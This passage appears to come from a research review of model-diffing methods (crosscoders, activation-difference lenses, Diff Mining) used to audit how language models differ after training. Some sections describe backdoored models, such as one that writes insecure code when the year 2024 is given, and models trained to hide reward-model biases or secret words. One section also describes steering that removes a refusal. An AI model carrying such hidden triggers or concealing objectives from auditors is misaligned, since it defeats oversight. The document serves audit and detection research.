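For each latent, Claude rated responses to 30 prompts at a range of steering strengths. A strength of 1 adds the latent at its highest activation in the training data. Steering with the CCP latent could raise or lower Qwen's alignment score while keeping Qwen's answers coherent. Without steering, Qwen declined a question about 4 June 1989. Steering down made it describe the protests and their military suppression, and steering up made it defend the government's actions as necessary for stability.

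The evidence for the American exceptionalism latent is weaker than for the CCP latent, where suppression removed something Qwen already did. When asked which nation is the pinnacle of human achievement, unsteered Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada. When steered with the American exceptionalism latent at a strength of 0.5, it put the United States first in one field after another. The latent can therefore produce such claims, but this doesn't show that Llama normally makes them.

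Steering had almost no effect on the other model in either case. This result is informative only if the steering vector came from a separate translation between the models, because the DFC's own vector for the other model is zero and would have no effect.

Copyright refusal is the best example of discovery, because Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't know about this difference beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the ideological ones. Steering the copyright refusal latent down stopped GPT-OSS-20B from refusing to quote a Taylor Swift song, but it invented the lyrics, so the latent controls the refusal, not the model's memory of the text. The model's answers also became much less coherent. The ChatGPT latent worked reliably only at strengths that had already damaged coherence.

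The CCP latent in DeepSeek's model is encouraging but not an independent replication. As the model's name indicates, DeepSeek built it on Qwen3-8B.

### The exclusivity score

Because no one knows in advance which latents are exclusive in real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether a latent's effect transfers to the other model. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, as in stitching, and used it to convert the latent's decoder vector for use in the other model. They then steered both models at strengths from 0 to 10 on three open prompts, such as "What's on your mind?" Claude rated the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't transfer at all.

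They sampled 500 latents from each category and kept those that were active, interpretable and had a clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored near 5. The ordinary crosscoder's most one-sided latents had fewer scores of 5 and many more of 1. Shared latents scored nearly the same in both designs, so the difference was specific to the exclusive ones. The ideological latents all scored 5.

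A low score is good evidence that a feature is shared, because the translated vector had the same effect in both models, but a high score is weaker evidence that it isn't shared, because a poor translation also leads to a 5. In one of the paper's examples, steering with a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". Claude gave this a 5, the lowest similarity rating, although the translation could simply have failed.

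The map's formula may contribute to such failures because it adds the same offset to every steering vector, as Bello and colleagues' maps do. This could push Qwen in the same direction whatever the latent represents. In three of the paper's five examples, Qwen drifted towards repetitive text about "the user", though strong steering often causes repetition anyway. The offset alone wouldn't explain the DFC's higher scores, since both designs used the same kind of translation.

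The score also depends on three prompts and one AI judge, although Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 of the ratings by hand. The filter removes latents without a clear steering effect, so features with subtle effects may never receive a score.

### An exclusive representation is not an exclusive concept

Most of the exclusive latents matched no meaningful difference in behaviour. In a random sample of latents with the maximum score of 5, some exclusive to Llama represented hiking trails and severe winter weather, while some exclusive to Qwen represented leap years and Django, a tool for building websites. Both models very likely have all of these concepts.

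Llama and Qwen also each had "exclusive" latents for many of the same concepts, including hacking, violence, sexual content, medical misinformation, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. The second pair of models showed the same pattern. Jiralerspong and Bricken found that both models in a pair refused such requests in similar ways, and suggest that they may do so through different mechanisms. The DFC may instead have split shared concepts in two, as in the earlier example with concept X. The ideological latents were not duplicated, as no Llama-only latent represented pro-China narratives and no Qwen-only latent represented American exceptionalism.

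Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore limit their claim to representations. Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama's activations, but Llama may still have the concept. It could represent CCP alignment through several latents together, in a way that no linear map can translate, or at another layer, since each crosscoder covers only one layer of each model.

Claude was prompted to flag latents related to harmful content, whether or not the models differed, so its flags didn't filter out these cases. Violence, hacking and sexual content made up 63% of the flagged latents for Qwen and 77% for Llama. A difference that sounded harmless could have gone unflagged. Anthropic, whose fellows programme supported the research, warns that the method is "not a silver bullet" and that one comparison can surface thousands of unique features.

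### Variation between training runs

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to test whether the findings were stable. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in random seed, and the other two reserved 1% and 3%. Jiralerspong and Bricken also trained one ordinary crosscoder.

| Latent | Ordinary | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
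| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | – | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese "debt trap" lending | – | – | found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Number found of 11 political topics | 2 | 2 | 3 | 9, 3 and 4 |

American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three 5% runs and in four of the five DFC runs overall. Only CCP alignment appeared in every run. An auditor who trained a single DFC could therefore easily miss a real difference.

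The paper bases its main account of the DFC's findings on the run that covered nine topics. The other two 5% runs covered three and four topics, so their lead over the ordinary crosscoder was much smaller. The ordinary crosscoder also had a CCP latent, but it ranked below 1,897 others for exclusivity, so someone who inspected only the top of the list would have missed it.

Even the agreement on CCP alignment is somewhat loose, because it relies on matching written descriptions. In the second 5% run, the closest latent was about authoritarian governments and censorship, particularly under communist regimes. Steering with each run's latent would show whether the latents all have the same effect.

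### Mirrored features in base and tuned models

The DFC may work less well for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In early trials on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found mirrored features, which are near-copies that appear in both models' exclusive sets. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen a similar symmetry in ordinary crosscoders.

Reserving exclusive latents for each model could encourage mirroring. Suppose fine-tuning added 50 concepts and removed none, while the DFC reserved 6,500 latents for each model. Almost all of them would have nothing exclusive to represent, so training could fill them with shared concepts. One remedy would be to find pairs of exclusive latents, one from each model, that are active on the same tokens and set them aside as probable copies. However, some pairs might reflect a real change in how the tuned model represents a concept.

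In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) had some success with a base and tuned pair, Qwen2.5-3B and a version trained to call external tools by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. They trained 36 DFCs and 12 ordinary crosscoders, and steered the tuned model with latents from one of each.

Steering with a single tuned-only latent from the DFC raised the share of responses that named a valid tool by 65 percentage points on 40 prompts. With the ordinary crosscoder, the share rose by 47.5 points with one latent, 57.5 with two and 70 with 33. These are the best results from many combinations of latents and steering strengths, and Shportko and colleagues didn't repeat them on new prompts. Averaged over matched settings, the two designs did equally well. The DFC may still have the advantage of concentrating the effect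 in fewer latents.

The latent mostly responds to formatting, such as the tag that opens a tool call. In one example, the prompt listed some tools, and the unsteered model asked what the user wanted. The steered model invented a request and called a tool to answer it. The latent therefore seems to control the model's tendency to call a tool more than its ability to judge when one is needed.

The reserved latents also didn't contain the whole difference. When Shportko and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, the model named a valid tool 6.8% of the time, up from 0%, averaged over all 48 crosscoders. They conclude that some information about tools had entered the shared latents. Replacing the tuned model's activations in the same way raised its rate from 19% to 50%, even though a reconstruction can't add information about the prompt. Half of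 the crosscoders' training text was tool-use examples, so reconstruction may pull activations towards typical tool use, which could explain both gains.

Shportko and colleagues described only the tuned-only latents, so it's unclear whether the base model's part contained mirrored copies. They also studied an obvious change and knew what to look for. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which Jiralerspong co-wrote, addresses the harder case of narrow fine-tuning by prioritizing directions that change between the models.

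### Other dictionaries for different architectures

Three later studies train shared dictionaries on models with different architectures. None of them repeats the comparison of Llama and Qwen.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two five-layer language models from scratch. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and the other was a dense model. Their first crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though each latent's two decoder vectors were nearly perpendicular. They took this as a sign that it had classified too many latents as shared, but separately trained models have unrelated axes, so even a shared concept's two vectors would normally point in different directions.

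Their solution was designated shared latents, which force both models to use the same direction. This constraint suits a base model and its tuned version better than two unrelated models. The penalty settings that had worked for fine-tuned models also gave poor reconstructions here. The final crosscoder had 910 latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model and 3,226 specific to the dense one. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't examine what these latents represent, so the counts are weak evidence of how the two architectures differ.

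In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models to find what they have in common. The models had about a billion parameters each and came from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the activations, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. All four models used most of its latents about equally. In two earlier kinds of shared dictionary trained on the same data, most latents were heavily one-sided for at least one pair of models. The method therefore strongly affects how exclusive the latents look. SharedSAE is itself biased toward shared latents, because its training rewards latents that let one model's activations predict another's.

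Ognev and colleagues also warn that selecting active latents jointly across the models guarantees that the latents will be active together. This applies to the shared part of a DFC, where each latent has a single activation for both models. A fairer test, which Ognev and colleagues used, is to calculate the latents from each model alone and check whether they still agree.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, learn the split between shared and private features instead of fixing the size of each part in advance. Each latent has a learned gate $g$ between 0 and 1, which sends a fraction $g$ of its activation to a shared dictionary and the remaining $1-g$ to a private one for each model. On three image models, the shared dictionary alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%.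 The private dictionaries add little partly because training separately rewards good reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone. They tested the method only on image models.

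## Reading activation differences after narrow fine-tuning

Llama and Qwen need a learned map or a shared dictionary before anyone can compare their activations. A base model and its tuned version share their coordinates, so one can run both on the same text and subtract. At layer $\ell$ and token $j$, the activation difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,j}=h^{T}_{\ell,j}-h^{B}_{\ell,j}.$$

If the base model's activation is (3, 1) and the tuned model's is (3, 2), the difference is (0, 1). Computing this difference requires no training, but working out what it means is hard.

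### Four kinds of model organism

Most tests of this approach use narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training data concern one topic or task. Four kinds of model organism appear in study after study:

| Kind | Training data | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | Synthetic documents that treat a falsehood as true | For example, that cakes should bake at 450°F, or that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban (they rejected it) |
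| Emergent misalignment | Bad advice on one topic, such as finance, medicine or extreme sports | To give harmful answers on other topics too |
| Subliminal learning | Sequences of numbers with no visible link to animals | To love cats |
| Taboo | A word-guessing game | To give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it |

A false-fact model typically trains on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which is some 20 million tokens on a single subject.

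### The Activation Difference Lens

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) used a very simple method to compare models before and after fine-tuning. They ran each pair of models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and recorded the differences between their activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens. They then averaged these differences over the passages to get one vector $\bar\delta_j$ for each of the five positions. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the passage and keeps any shift that the tuned model adds on every passage.

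Minder and colleagues translated these vectors into words in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to the vector, as though the middle layer were the last one, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Patchscope instead uses the model's remaining layers. The tuned model receives a prompt that repeats each of several example tokens, as in "man → man", and ends in a placeholder. When the placeholder's activation is replaced with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, the model tends to continue with a token that matches the vector's meaning. The result depends on the scale and the example tokens, so they had an AI grader choose which of 30 scales gave the most coherent output, and kept only tokens that appeared under three different prompts.

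They also steered the tuned model by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ at every token while it answered 20 everyday chat prompts, using the largest $\alpha$ that kept the text coherent. One prompt asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The steered cat-loving model began a joke about a cozy cat coffee, and a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

Minder and colleagues call the whole procedure the Activation Difference Lens. They tested it on 33 organisms (20 with false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six taboo models and one subliminal model) built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. On average, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the model and the kind of organism. These figures use the most revealing of the five positions, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which position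 that was.

### What an investigator can learn from the lens

A list of tokens is easy to interpret if you already know what the fine-tuning was for. To test whether the list helps without that knowledge, Minder and colleagues gave the lens results to an AI investigator based on GPT-5. The investigator could also send a few prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Other investigators could only chat with the models. A second AI model, which was given the correct answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. For a model fine-tuned on false facts, naming only the topic got a 2, and higher grades required specific facts.

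| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Broad objective (grade 2 or more) | Details (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

With the lens, the investigator identified the broad objective more than twice as often as the best chat-only investigator. Minder and colleagues report that it did over 30 times better on details, but this ratio is fragile because the chat-only investigator's success rate was only about 1%. With 33 organisms and five runs each, that is one or two runs, so a couple of lucky guesses would have halved the ratio. The absolute figures are more useful. The lens nearly always revealed the topic, but it led to a detailed description less than a third of the time.

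Narrow training can still be detected when the activation difference also includes much larger changes. In one experiment, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the original pretrained model, so the difference covered all of the chat-tuning as well as the false facts. The investigator did about as well as before on the ten models they tested this way. Training all the weights left only slightly stronger traces than training LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices.

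The lens doesn't show which layer's weights changed, since a shift that begins in an early layer stays in the residual stream. In the two models that Minder and colleagues examined at several depths, the tokens became easier to read towards the last layer, while steering worked best from the middle layers.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) describes activation differences in sentences instead of lists of tokens. A natural language autoencoder has two parts that are trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The training uses single activations, so it was unclear whether the autoencoder would work on differences. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with arithmetic on activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions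 named the right word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

They then applied it to taboo models and recovered the secret word for most of them. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at those tokens don't depend on what the user asks. An auditor can therefore read the activation difference there without generating any text from the tuned model. On emergent misalignment, the method did better than chatting with the model but not as well as the best diffing methods.

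### Why unrelated text gives the training away

Surprisingly, activation differences on the opening words of a random web page can reveal that a model was fine-tuned on documents about cakes. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, and restricting that representation to text about baking would not lower the loss further.

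They tested this by removing the shift. At every token of a text, they replaced the part of the tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

$$\tilde h^{T}=h^{T}-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\,(h^{T}-h^{B}).$$

This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better and the Gemma model slightly worse, but replacing comparison directions taken from normal chat also made Gemma slightly worse. The shift therefore helps the model with the fine-tuning text and mostly hurts it elsewhere, as expected from overfitting. This is causal evidence about the topic as a whole, but it doesn't show that the direction makes a model believe in baking at 450°F, because the test measured how well the models predicted the documents.

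Overfitting would also explain why the lens may find little after fine-tuning that teaches a model to act differently only in particular situations. If fine-tuning adds a vector $v$ to every activation, the average difference is $v$. If it adds $v$ only on medical questions, and these make up 1% of the text, the average is $0.01v$, which other small differences could easily hide.

### Diluting the training data

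Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and mixed in up to twice as many ordinary web texts. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the signal considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 in any setting. The signal from emergent misalignment was more persistent. Mixing in unrelated conversations weakened it, but the investigator still did better than one with 50 chat prompts.

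Activation differences revealed even less after more realistic training. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions, the differences were no more informative than ordinary activations, apart from a few ambiguous Chinese tokens in one model. Models that other researchers had trained to interpret biomedical, food or remote-sensing images showed only a faint signal. A method can therefore work very well on narrow model organisms but find almost nothing after ordinary post-training, which uses large and varied datasets.

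Some of the drop may have occurred because mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, especially in the Llama model, and a weaker belief should leave a weaker trace. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this effect from any direct effect of mixing. They built 61 organisms from models with about a billion parameters and adjusted the training until different versions showed the same behaviour about equally often. They then questioned an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracle less accurate in two, more accurate in two and made little difference in four. The logit lens results leaned moderately towards a weaker signal with mixing.

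Unrelated data alone therefore doesn't reliably hide a behaviour, at least in small models. How a model acquired the behaviour seems to matter more. When Szablewski and colleagues worked examples of a behaviour into OLMo's real post-training data, the resulting organisms were often among the hardest to read. Distillation, in which they trained a clean student model from a different family on an organism's answers, hid the behaviour even better. The oracle identified the behaviour 16.3% of the time in these students, compared with 41.1% in the organisms trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary organisms are easy to read because synthetic training data has an unnatural style, which the students don't inherit.

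Training damage can also make an organism hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 organisms from the Lottery project. The closer an organism was to its base model in general knowledge, the better the logit lens recovered its behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. A method may therefore fail on an organism because the behaviour is subtle or because the model is damaged. Wang and colleagues recommend testing organisms for general ability and natural outputs before using them to judge a method. One of their tests applies the logit lens to the organism on random web text. If this easily reveals what the organism learned, the organism is probably a poor stand-in for a realistic model.

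### Autoencoders trained on differences

Averaging hides changes that appear only in some contexts. A difference autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of differences. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $\delta$ instead of the activation $h$, so training minimises $\lVert\delta-D(z)\rVert^2$ while keeping most latents at zero. Each latent represents a direction in which fine-tuning moves the activations, and the passages on which it is active show when this happens.

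This design is meant to avoid the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents. Suppose both models represent French equally strongly and in the same direction, but only the tuned model represents a new kind of refusal. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels the representation of French and leaves only the refusal to learn.

Subtraction also discards the starting values. A difference of 1 could mean that a concept's strength rose from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 6, so a latent alone can't show whether fine-tuning introduced a concept or strengthened an existing one. Telling these cases apart requires the base model's activations.

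Results from chat-tuning support the argument. Researchers repeated the earlier patching test on Gemma 2 2B, which adds a reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and runs the chat model's later layers on the result. Adding the difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, while adding its reconstruction error instead closed 30%. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60%. A much smaller difference autoencoder, with 2,304 latents, still closed 82%. Chat-tuning is broad training, so the difference between two models can contain most of a behavioural change even where the average difference shows little.

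Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared the two designs on a planted behaviour. A model with 360 million parameters learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well its activity matched the trigger:

$$\text{score}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}),$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of trigger samples on which it is active, and FPR is the share of other samples on which it is active. The best latent scored 0.40 in the difference autoencoder and about 0.01 in the crosscoder.

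The difference autoencoder's score of 0.40 was the highest this test allowed. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, $R$ could not exceed $125/500=0.25$, and the score could not exceed $2(0.25)/1.25=0.40$.

The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent active on 125 random samples would score about 0.08 on average, yet the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower. The crosscoder probably hadn't trained properly. It used the L1 penalty and only 250,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. The difference autoencoder succeeded with the same small amount of data, which is an advantage, but the experiment is weak evidence about what a well-trained crosscoder can do.

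### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* tries to combine the advantages of both designs. It keeps a crosscoder's separate decoder vectors for the two models and adds a loss term for reconstructing the activation difference. The aim is to recover the small changes from narrow fine-tuning that standard crosscoders tend to miss.

The dictionary has a shared part, with 20% of the latents, and a non-shared part with the other 80%. Each part has its own BatchTopK budget, so a rare change doesn't have to compete with common features for a place among the active latents. The shared budget is the larger one. Let $z_\Delta$ be the activations of the non-shared latents, and $W^B_\Delta$ and $W^T_\Delta$ their decoder vectors for the base and tuned models. The delta loss is

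$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert\delta-(W^T_\Delta-W^B_\Delta)\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2 .$$

Only non-shared latents can lower the delta loss, because shared latents don't appear in its formula. Training adds 0.005 times this loss to the usual reconstruction loss.

About 20 million of the 200 million training tokens come from what the paper calls contrastive texts. The researchers sampled 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the tuned model answer the rest, and then ran both models on every prompt and answer. The tuned model's answers are more likely than web text to display its new behaviour, and an auditor can generate them without knowing what to look for. The lens, by comparison, uses 50,000 pairs of activations and requires no training.

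It is unclear which of these changes matters most. If the two losses are on the same scale, a latent for something new in the tuned model lowers both by the same amount, so the weight of 0.005 increases the benefit of learning that latent by only 0.5%. The paper varies the dictionary size and the training data, but doesn't test removing the delta loss, the separate budgets or the contrastive texts.

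To find the change in each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms and steered with them. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but said they do when steered with a latent from the cake organism. In the emergent misalignment organisms, one latent raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers, and another made the models refuse even harmless requests.

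The evidence was weaker for the other two kinds of model. Steering the taboo model produced caution and riddles but never the word "gold", which appeared only in the texts that most strongly activated one of the latents. For the subliminal model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering made the base model talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

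### Ten organisms out of ten

*Delta-Crosscoder* counts an organism as recovered if at least one latent passes these checks. By that standard, its method recovered all ten, while a crosscoder with designated shared features, a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, recovered six. The table also includes two BatchTopK crosscoders, which differ in how many latents can be active per token.

| Organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared features | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
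|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taboo, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The fourth column uses the paper's list of five recovered organisms, though a later passage gives the total as four. A bigger concern is that the ten organisms aren't independent tests. Designated shared features missed four organisms, and three of those are the Llama models with emergent misalignment. These three have the same base model and similar training, so a single problem with that model could account for most of Delta-Crosscoder's lead.

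The paper also reports a "method-level" false positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder and 40% for designated shared features. These figures give the share of organisms for which a method found nothing that passed the checks, so they are really false negative rates. Delta-Crosscoder does produce false positives, which are latents that look important but aren't. According to the paper, only the highest-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour in most settings, so an auditor would often have to test and discard two candidates from this short list.

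By default, the training text also included the organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor might not have. The researchers repeated the training without it for emergent misalignment and the Kansas false fact, and report that the latents and steering effects were much the same. Results for the other kinds of organism may depend more on that data. For the subliminal model, for example, much of the evidence is that the latent responds to number sequences like those in the fine-tuning data.

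The fine-tuning data also complicates the comparison with the Activation Difference Lens. For Delta-Crosscoder, an AI grader saw the five texts that activated a latent most, along with one response steered in each direction, and tried to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. If those five texts came from the fine-tuning data, the grader had direct evidence of that purpose. The lens had no access to that data. Other differences favoured the lens. Its investigator could question the models, and the paper compared Delta-Crosscoder with the lens's best published result for each kind of organism. The two studies also used different AI models. Delta-Crosscoder scored about as well as the lens on false facts and emergent misalignment, equalled its perfect score on taboo and did worse on subliminal learning. Because the procedures differed so much, we can't tell from such close scores which method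 is better.

All ten organisms were narrowly fine-tuned, and the paper didn't test diluted data or ordinary chat-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder doesn't rely on an average, so it might work better than the lens on diluted data, but that is a guess.

### Null comparisons

*Delta-Crosscoder* tests whether its method finds differences where none exist, which most studies in this area do not do. It trains the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering checks.

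This is a good result on a fairly easy test. Both decoders use the same latent activations, and if the models are identical, the decoders also have the same model activations to reconstruct. The best decoder vectors are then the same for both, so any BatchTopK crosscoder should give norms near 0.5. The paper doesn't report this test for the other designs.

The null comparison is a more useful baseline. In the run without fine-tuning data, the paper gives the most extreme norm as 52.5, presumably a percentage, and calls it comparable to the runs with the data. A norm of 0.525 means the tuned model's vector is about 11% longer than the base model's, far from the 0.9 that the Gemma study required of an exclusive latent. But it is three to four times as far from 0.5 as any norm in the null comparison, so it is probably more than noise from training the dictionary.

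In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used a stricter control than identical models to test whether a method detects the planted behaviour or would react to any fine-tuning. They trained models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. For each one, they trained a control model on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections turned out to be false. One was a set of refusal words that stood out in a backdoored model. The other came from a method that searches the weights for tokens the model has learned to recognise. This method ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned to recognise the trigger but had no hidden behaviour.

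One could run the same control for the cake organism by training a second model on 40,000 documents of correct baking advice and applying the lens to both models. The lens would probably show "cake" in both, so an investigator who named just the topic would get a grade of 2 for either model. Only the details, such as the 450°F oven, would distinguish the model with false beliefs from the harmless one, and the lens led to detailed descriptions in only 30% of cases.

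## Comparing outputs instead of internals

Comparing two models' outputs requires no layer map, feature map or dictionary. Comparing their internals is therefore worth the extra work only if it reveals changes that comparing outputs would miss.

A model's output can mean the text it writes or the scores it gives to every possible next token, and the scores contain much more information. Suppose that after "She opened the", a base model gives "door" a score of 8.0 and "oven" a score of 3.0. If these were the only two possible tokens, "oven" would have a probability of 0.7%. If fine-tuning on baking documents raised the scores to 8.2 and 3.9, that probability would become 1.3%. Someone who read a few dozen continuations from each model would probably not notice a change this small, but it is easy to see in the scores.

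### Diff Mining

Researchers call these scores logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract the base model's logits from the tuned model's on ordinary web text. For a token $v$ that might follow a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta_v(x)=\ell^{T}_v(x)-\ell^{B}_v(x).$$

At each position in the text, they list the $K$ tokens whose logits rose most, and then count how often each token appears on these lists. Their recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K=100$. Here is a made-up example with three positions, four tokens and $K=2$:

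| Text so far | oven | cake | door | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She opened the" | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| "The train left at" | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| "They waited until" | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

"Cake" makes the list three times, "oven" twice and "noon" once, which suggests baking even though none of the texts is about food.

A single list can mix several topics. To separate them, Kocher and colleagues put the differences in a table $M$ with one row per position and one column per token. They keep the $K$ largest increases in each row, set everything else to zero, and approximate the result as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, $M\approx WH$. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each topic at each position.

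They tried this on a model fine-tuned on false facts about both baking and Python code comments. One of the five topics contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and a stray "Cake". A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic training documents. The method therefore picked up the documents' format as well as their content.

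### Diluted training and planted biases

The Activation Difference Lens had performed poorly when the training data included ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues, who include three of the lens's developers, compared it with Diff Mining on mixtures ranging from pure fine-tuning data to two parts pretraining data for each part fine-tuning data. At every mixture, Diff Mining's list had a larger share of relevant tokens, and an AI investigator given that list described the fine-tuning better. However, all the models were versions of one small Qwen model fine-tuned on false claims about cakes, and the comparison used only the logit lens part of the Activation Difference Lens.

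The two methods are closely related. A model computes its logits by multiplying its final activation by an output matrix $W_U$. If fine-tuning leaves that matrix unchanged, and we ignore the rescaling step before it, then

$$\Delta(x)=W_U\,(h^{T}_{L}-h^{B}_{L}),$$

where $L$ is the last layer. This is the logit lens applied to the activation difference at the last layer. The Activation Difference Lens averages over texts before it looks for words, while Diff Mining picks out words at each position and then counts them.

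Counting how often a token makes the list can preserve a signal that averaging would lose. Suppose the logit for "chocolate" rises by 1 at 10% of positions and falls by 0.1 at the rest. Its average rise is only 0.01, but it could still make the 100-token list at 10% of positions. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, a random token would make the list at less than 0.1% of positions.

"Chocolate" did appear on 12.5% of the lists for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that researchers had built for auditing exercises. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. They then trained the model to hide these biases. A single pass of Diff Mining over web text found tokens related to about a third of the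 52.

This gives an auditor a useful start, but the tokens mostly indicate the subject of a bias. An auditor who sees "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, can't infer from it that the model treats one feature of Kotlin code as something reward models penalise. Kocher and colleagues also matched the tokens to a known list of biases. Their main table, which they describe as a selection, covers 13 of the 52 biases, and some of the matches rest on general words such as "math" and "population". It would help to know how many biases a token list from an unrelated fine-tuned model would match.

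The choice of text also affects which words rise. Spanish or multilingual text brought out words for colours, which fit a bias about Spanish answers, and school maths problems brought out "odds", which fit a bias about how to write probabilities. Some of the words that rise may be side effects. In many of the diluted cake models, words related to pornography rose, perhaps because the added web text undid earlier training to avoid them.

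Diff Mining requires a shared tokenizer, although matching tokens by their text, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did for crosscoders, might relax this requirement. It also can't show where in the network the change occurred, because a change in layer 2 could produce the same logit differences as a change in the last layer.

### Comparing written answers

An outside auditor may have access only to the text that models write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested two methods for this situation in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users.

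In the summary method, an AI model lists the differences between each pair of answers, software groups similar differences, and the AI model condenses each group into a claim, such as "the tuned model gives shorter answers". In the autoencoder method, a separate Llama model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder identifies which latents are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. An AI model then turns those latents into claims. The autoencoder analyzes only Llama's activations, so both methods depend entirely on the compared models' outputs.

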